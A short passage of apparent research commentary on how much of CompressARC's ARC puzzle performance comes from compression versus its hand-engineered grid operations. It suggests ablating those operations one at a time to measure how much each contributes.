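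It is harder to judge how much of CompressARC's performance comes from compression, because the paper describes the system's architecture as "heavily engineered". Its designers chose operations that suit coloured grids, and these operations determine which rules have short descriptions. The uniform prior gave SeqCoder the same kind of help on synthetic sequences. CompressARC may score lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 because the newer puzzles need rules its designers did not provide for, or only because they are harder for any system. Removing its specialised operations one at a time would show how much each contributes.
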